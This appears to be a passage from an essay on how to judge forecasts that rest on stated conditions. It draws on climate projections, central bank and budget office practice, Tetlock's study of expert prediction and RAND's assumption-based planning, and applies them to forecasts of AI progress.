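The projection that passed at first and then failed dates from 1970. Like several others from that decade, it had two errors that offset each other. The model projected too much warming for a given forcing because it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, and its forcing was too low because it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

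The best-known of the five that gained a pass is Scenario B from James Hansen's group, which featured in testimony to Congress in 1988. It projected about 54% too much warming, and its forcing grew 27% too fast. Correcting for the forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21) leaves about 21% too much warming, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The wrong input therefore explains a little over half of the error.

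The rise from 10 passes to 14 makes the models look slightly better than they were. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79 with the correction, but a 1970 projection fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and still passed. Past forcing is hard to measure, and a wide margin of error makes the second test easier to pass. Five of the 17 projections also come from two papers by Hansen's group, so they aren't independent successes.

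The correction can also fail when the inputs follow an unusual path. Hansen's Scenario C, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000, failed the second test, although Scenarios A and B from the same model passed. The oceans respond slowly, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing stops increasing, and the simple ratio doesn't account for this.

### Interest rates that central banks set themselves

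A central bank's inflation forecast depends on the interest rate, which the bank controls. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, describe three assumptions a bank can make about the rate. The bank can assume that the rate will stay where it is or that it will follow the path investors expect, and both produce conditional forecasts. The bank can also use its own expectation of what it will do, which makes the forecast unconditional. Many banks have avoided the last option, partly because the public might mistake the expected path for a promise.

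In theory, the unconditional forecast should be the most accurate and the constant-rate forecast the least. The Bank of England's forecasts are a good test because the bank has published inflation and growth forecasts under each of the first two assumptions since 1998. The same forecasters made each pair at the same time, so the two differ only in the assumption. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld estimated what the bank's unconditional forecasts would have been and added inflation forecasts from Brazil's central bank.

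The choice made little difference. One of the largest gaps was for British inflation two years ahead, where assuming a constant rate made the typical error about 10% larger than using investors' expectations. For British growth, the constant-rate forecasts were usually the most accurate. Only seven of the comparisons for inflation and growth were statistically significant, and four of those went against the theory. The samples were small, so the tests could have missed a modest advantage for the unconditional forecasts.

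Wrong assumptions about the interest rate did little harm to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts because changes in the rate take a long time to affect inflation. For most of the two-year horizon, forecasts made under different rate assumptions were almost identical.

Other conditions matter more. Glas and Heinisch (2021) studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who also report what they expect for oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and wages. Their inflation forecasts were closely tied to their oil price expectations, and they could have been considerably more accurate with smaller errors about such conditions. The two studies are compatible, since the forecast error an assumption causes depends on how wrong the assumption is and how strongly the outcome responds to it. The growth of effective compute is more like the oil price, because correcting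 that assumption alone moved the date in Crox's rerun by more than five years.

### Budgets under laws that will change

The Congressional Budget Office must by law prepare a baseline for the federal budget, which assumes that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place for the next ten years. Almost everyone expects that assumption to fail, but Congress needs the baseline to measure what a bill would change. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a similar rule. According to OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026), its central forecast assumes the government's stated policy, though later changes in policy are "the rule rather than the exception".

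National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* explains that, for one evaluation, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adjusted its old projections for the effects of later legislation before measuring the errors. For example, if CBO projected an $800 billion deficit, Congress then passed a tax cut costing $100 billion, and the actual deficit was $950 billion, the adjusted projection would be $900 billion and the error would be $50 billion instead of $150 billion. The method depends on accurate estimates of what each law cost. If the tax cut actually cost $150 billion, the error would be zero.

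After this adjustment, CBO had overestimated the deficit for the first budget year by an average of 0.2% of GDP. It calculated a two-thirds chance that future deficits under current law would differ from its projections by no more than 1.1% of GDP. A later CBO evaluation of projections from 1984 to 2023 also found that the agency tended to overestimate deficits and was less accurate further ahead. CBO's near-term errors were similar to those of the president's administration.

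Both offices also explain their revisions regularly. CBO's reports usually describe what has changed since the previous projection and show how some alternative policies would affect the budget. In Britain, OBR is legally required to publish a report every year explaining why its forecasts differed from what happened, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The 2026 evaluation attributes a large part of the differences for 2024–25 to unexpected shocks, particularly the energy shock of 2022. It also examines how OBR estimates the effect of government spending and taxes on the economy, so it covers model error as well as input error.

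The OBR's forecast also assumes that no shocks will occur, and that condition could excuse almost any error. The yearly report makes the condition harder to abuse, because the OBR has to name the shock and show how much of the error it explains.

### Conditions that experts remember afterwards

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts often defended failed predictions by arguing that the conditions behind them had not been met. He had asked a range of experts for probabilities of political and economic events, usually with three possible outcomes, and followed the results for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome the same chance, and did worse than simple extrapolation of the recent past.

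The experts also commonly excused their own failed predictions by saying they had nearly been right, but almost none of them excused a rival's failed prediction on the same grounds.

Such uneven treatment can make a record that is no better than chance look good. Suppose an expert makes 20 yes-or-no predictions, each assuming that a particular government stays in power, and gets ten right and ten wrong. The government falls in ten of the cases, five where the prediction was right and five where it was wrong. If the expert excuses those five misses but keeps all ten successes, the record becomes ten out of 15, or 67%. If the expert excludes all ten cases, it is five out of ten, or 50%.

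An unmet condition is a fair defence of a wrong forecast only if the forecaster wrote it down beforehand, others can measure whether it held, and the forecaster also gives up credit for forecasts that came true after it failed. The climate study meets this standard. The modellers had published their assumptions about carbon dioxide, scientists measured the actual amount, and Hausfather and colleagues applied the correction to every projection, including the one that no longer passed as a result. The condition needs to be in writing because memory is unreliable. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they really had.

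Tetlock also adjusted the scoring to allow for some of the experts' excuses. He had divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate, and none of his adjustments closed the gap. When a result surprised them, the foxes revised their views by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, while the hedgehogs revised by 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs revised their views in the wrong direction.

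Stating more conditions did not always help. Tetlock asked some experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then had them give probabilities for many detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among the foxes. Even after the foxes scaled their numbers back to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A long list of routes to an AI catastrophe could inflate its estimated probability in the same way.

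The economist John Cochrane argued that some hedgehogs may be better at conditional forecasts than at the unconditional ones Tetlock mostly collected. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), Hanson replied that researchers could test this, but they would need far more forecasts than Tetlock's already enormous study had, because so many would be void when their conditions weren't met.

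### Listing assumptions before they fail

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the conditions that a plan depends on before they fail. The research institute RAND developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, which are those that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
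2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Choose "shaping" actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold or, if its failure would be welcome, to fail.
5. Choose "hedging" actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

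The first step, identifying the assumptions, is harder than it sounds. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan for future battles, eight of them unstated. One unstated assumption was that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book on the method, says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

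To find vulnerable assumptions, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep and working out the Army's new purpose by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant, without anyone having to predict them. An expert might ask, for example, whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, as the Army's plan assumed.

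Good signposts have to be unambiguous. If an enemy demonstrates a defence against long-range weapons, the Army knows roughly how long it has before that defence reaches the battlefield. It is much harder to say when the United Nations has replaced the United States as the main peacekeeper, because even several successful missions might not settle it.

The oil company Shell used a political signpost in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of the market. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit might disappear if the Soviet Union reformed, and they identified people who might lead such a reform. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist he brought to Moscow as his chief adviser in 1985. Shell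 could therefore recognise the political change while the limit was still in place.

There is no comparable evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate. Dewar and colleagues write that a single plan can't prove that a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with, and they judge their own method by whether planners find it useful.

### How far AI forecasters can copy these methods

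AI forecasters have adopted some of these practices. Crox corrected the inputs to an old model, much as climate scientists do, and the AI Futures Project regularly publishes updates that explain why its forecast dates have changed. Those updates resemble CBO's, but they are voluntary, and the group chooses how to grade itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's cruxes are similar to signposts, but the institute also attaches a revised risk estimate to each event.

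A full list of assumptions is rarer, though Epoch AI's 2022 study of training data came close. Even a clearly stated assumption can be hard to monitor. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, exclude a software-only singularity. An obvious signpost that this assumption was failing would be a year in which a company's algorithms improved much faster while its computing power for experiments stayed on trend. Outsiders can't reliably watch for this because companies don't publish enough about their experiments.

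Adjusting a forecast for a policy change is harder still. CBO can correct a projection for a tax cut because it has an estimate of its cost. AI forecasters have no similarly reliable estimate of how much a new chip export rule would slow Chinese labs, or how long a licensing law would delay American labs. If such a policy changes, they can either declare the old forecast void or guess at the correction.

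Besides the lack of an observed arrival date for human-level AI, the climate comparison has another problem, which is that AI progress affects its own inputs. This year's temperature has little effect on next year's emissions, so climate scientists can treat forcing as an input and temperature as the outcome. AI companies, however, buy more chips when their models earn more money. If a forecasting model from 2020 underestimated how useful AI would be by 2025, investment would exceed the model's assumptions as a result. Rerunning the forecasting model with the observed spending would then count part of its own error as an input error, making it look more accurate than it was.
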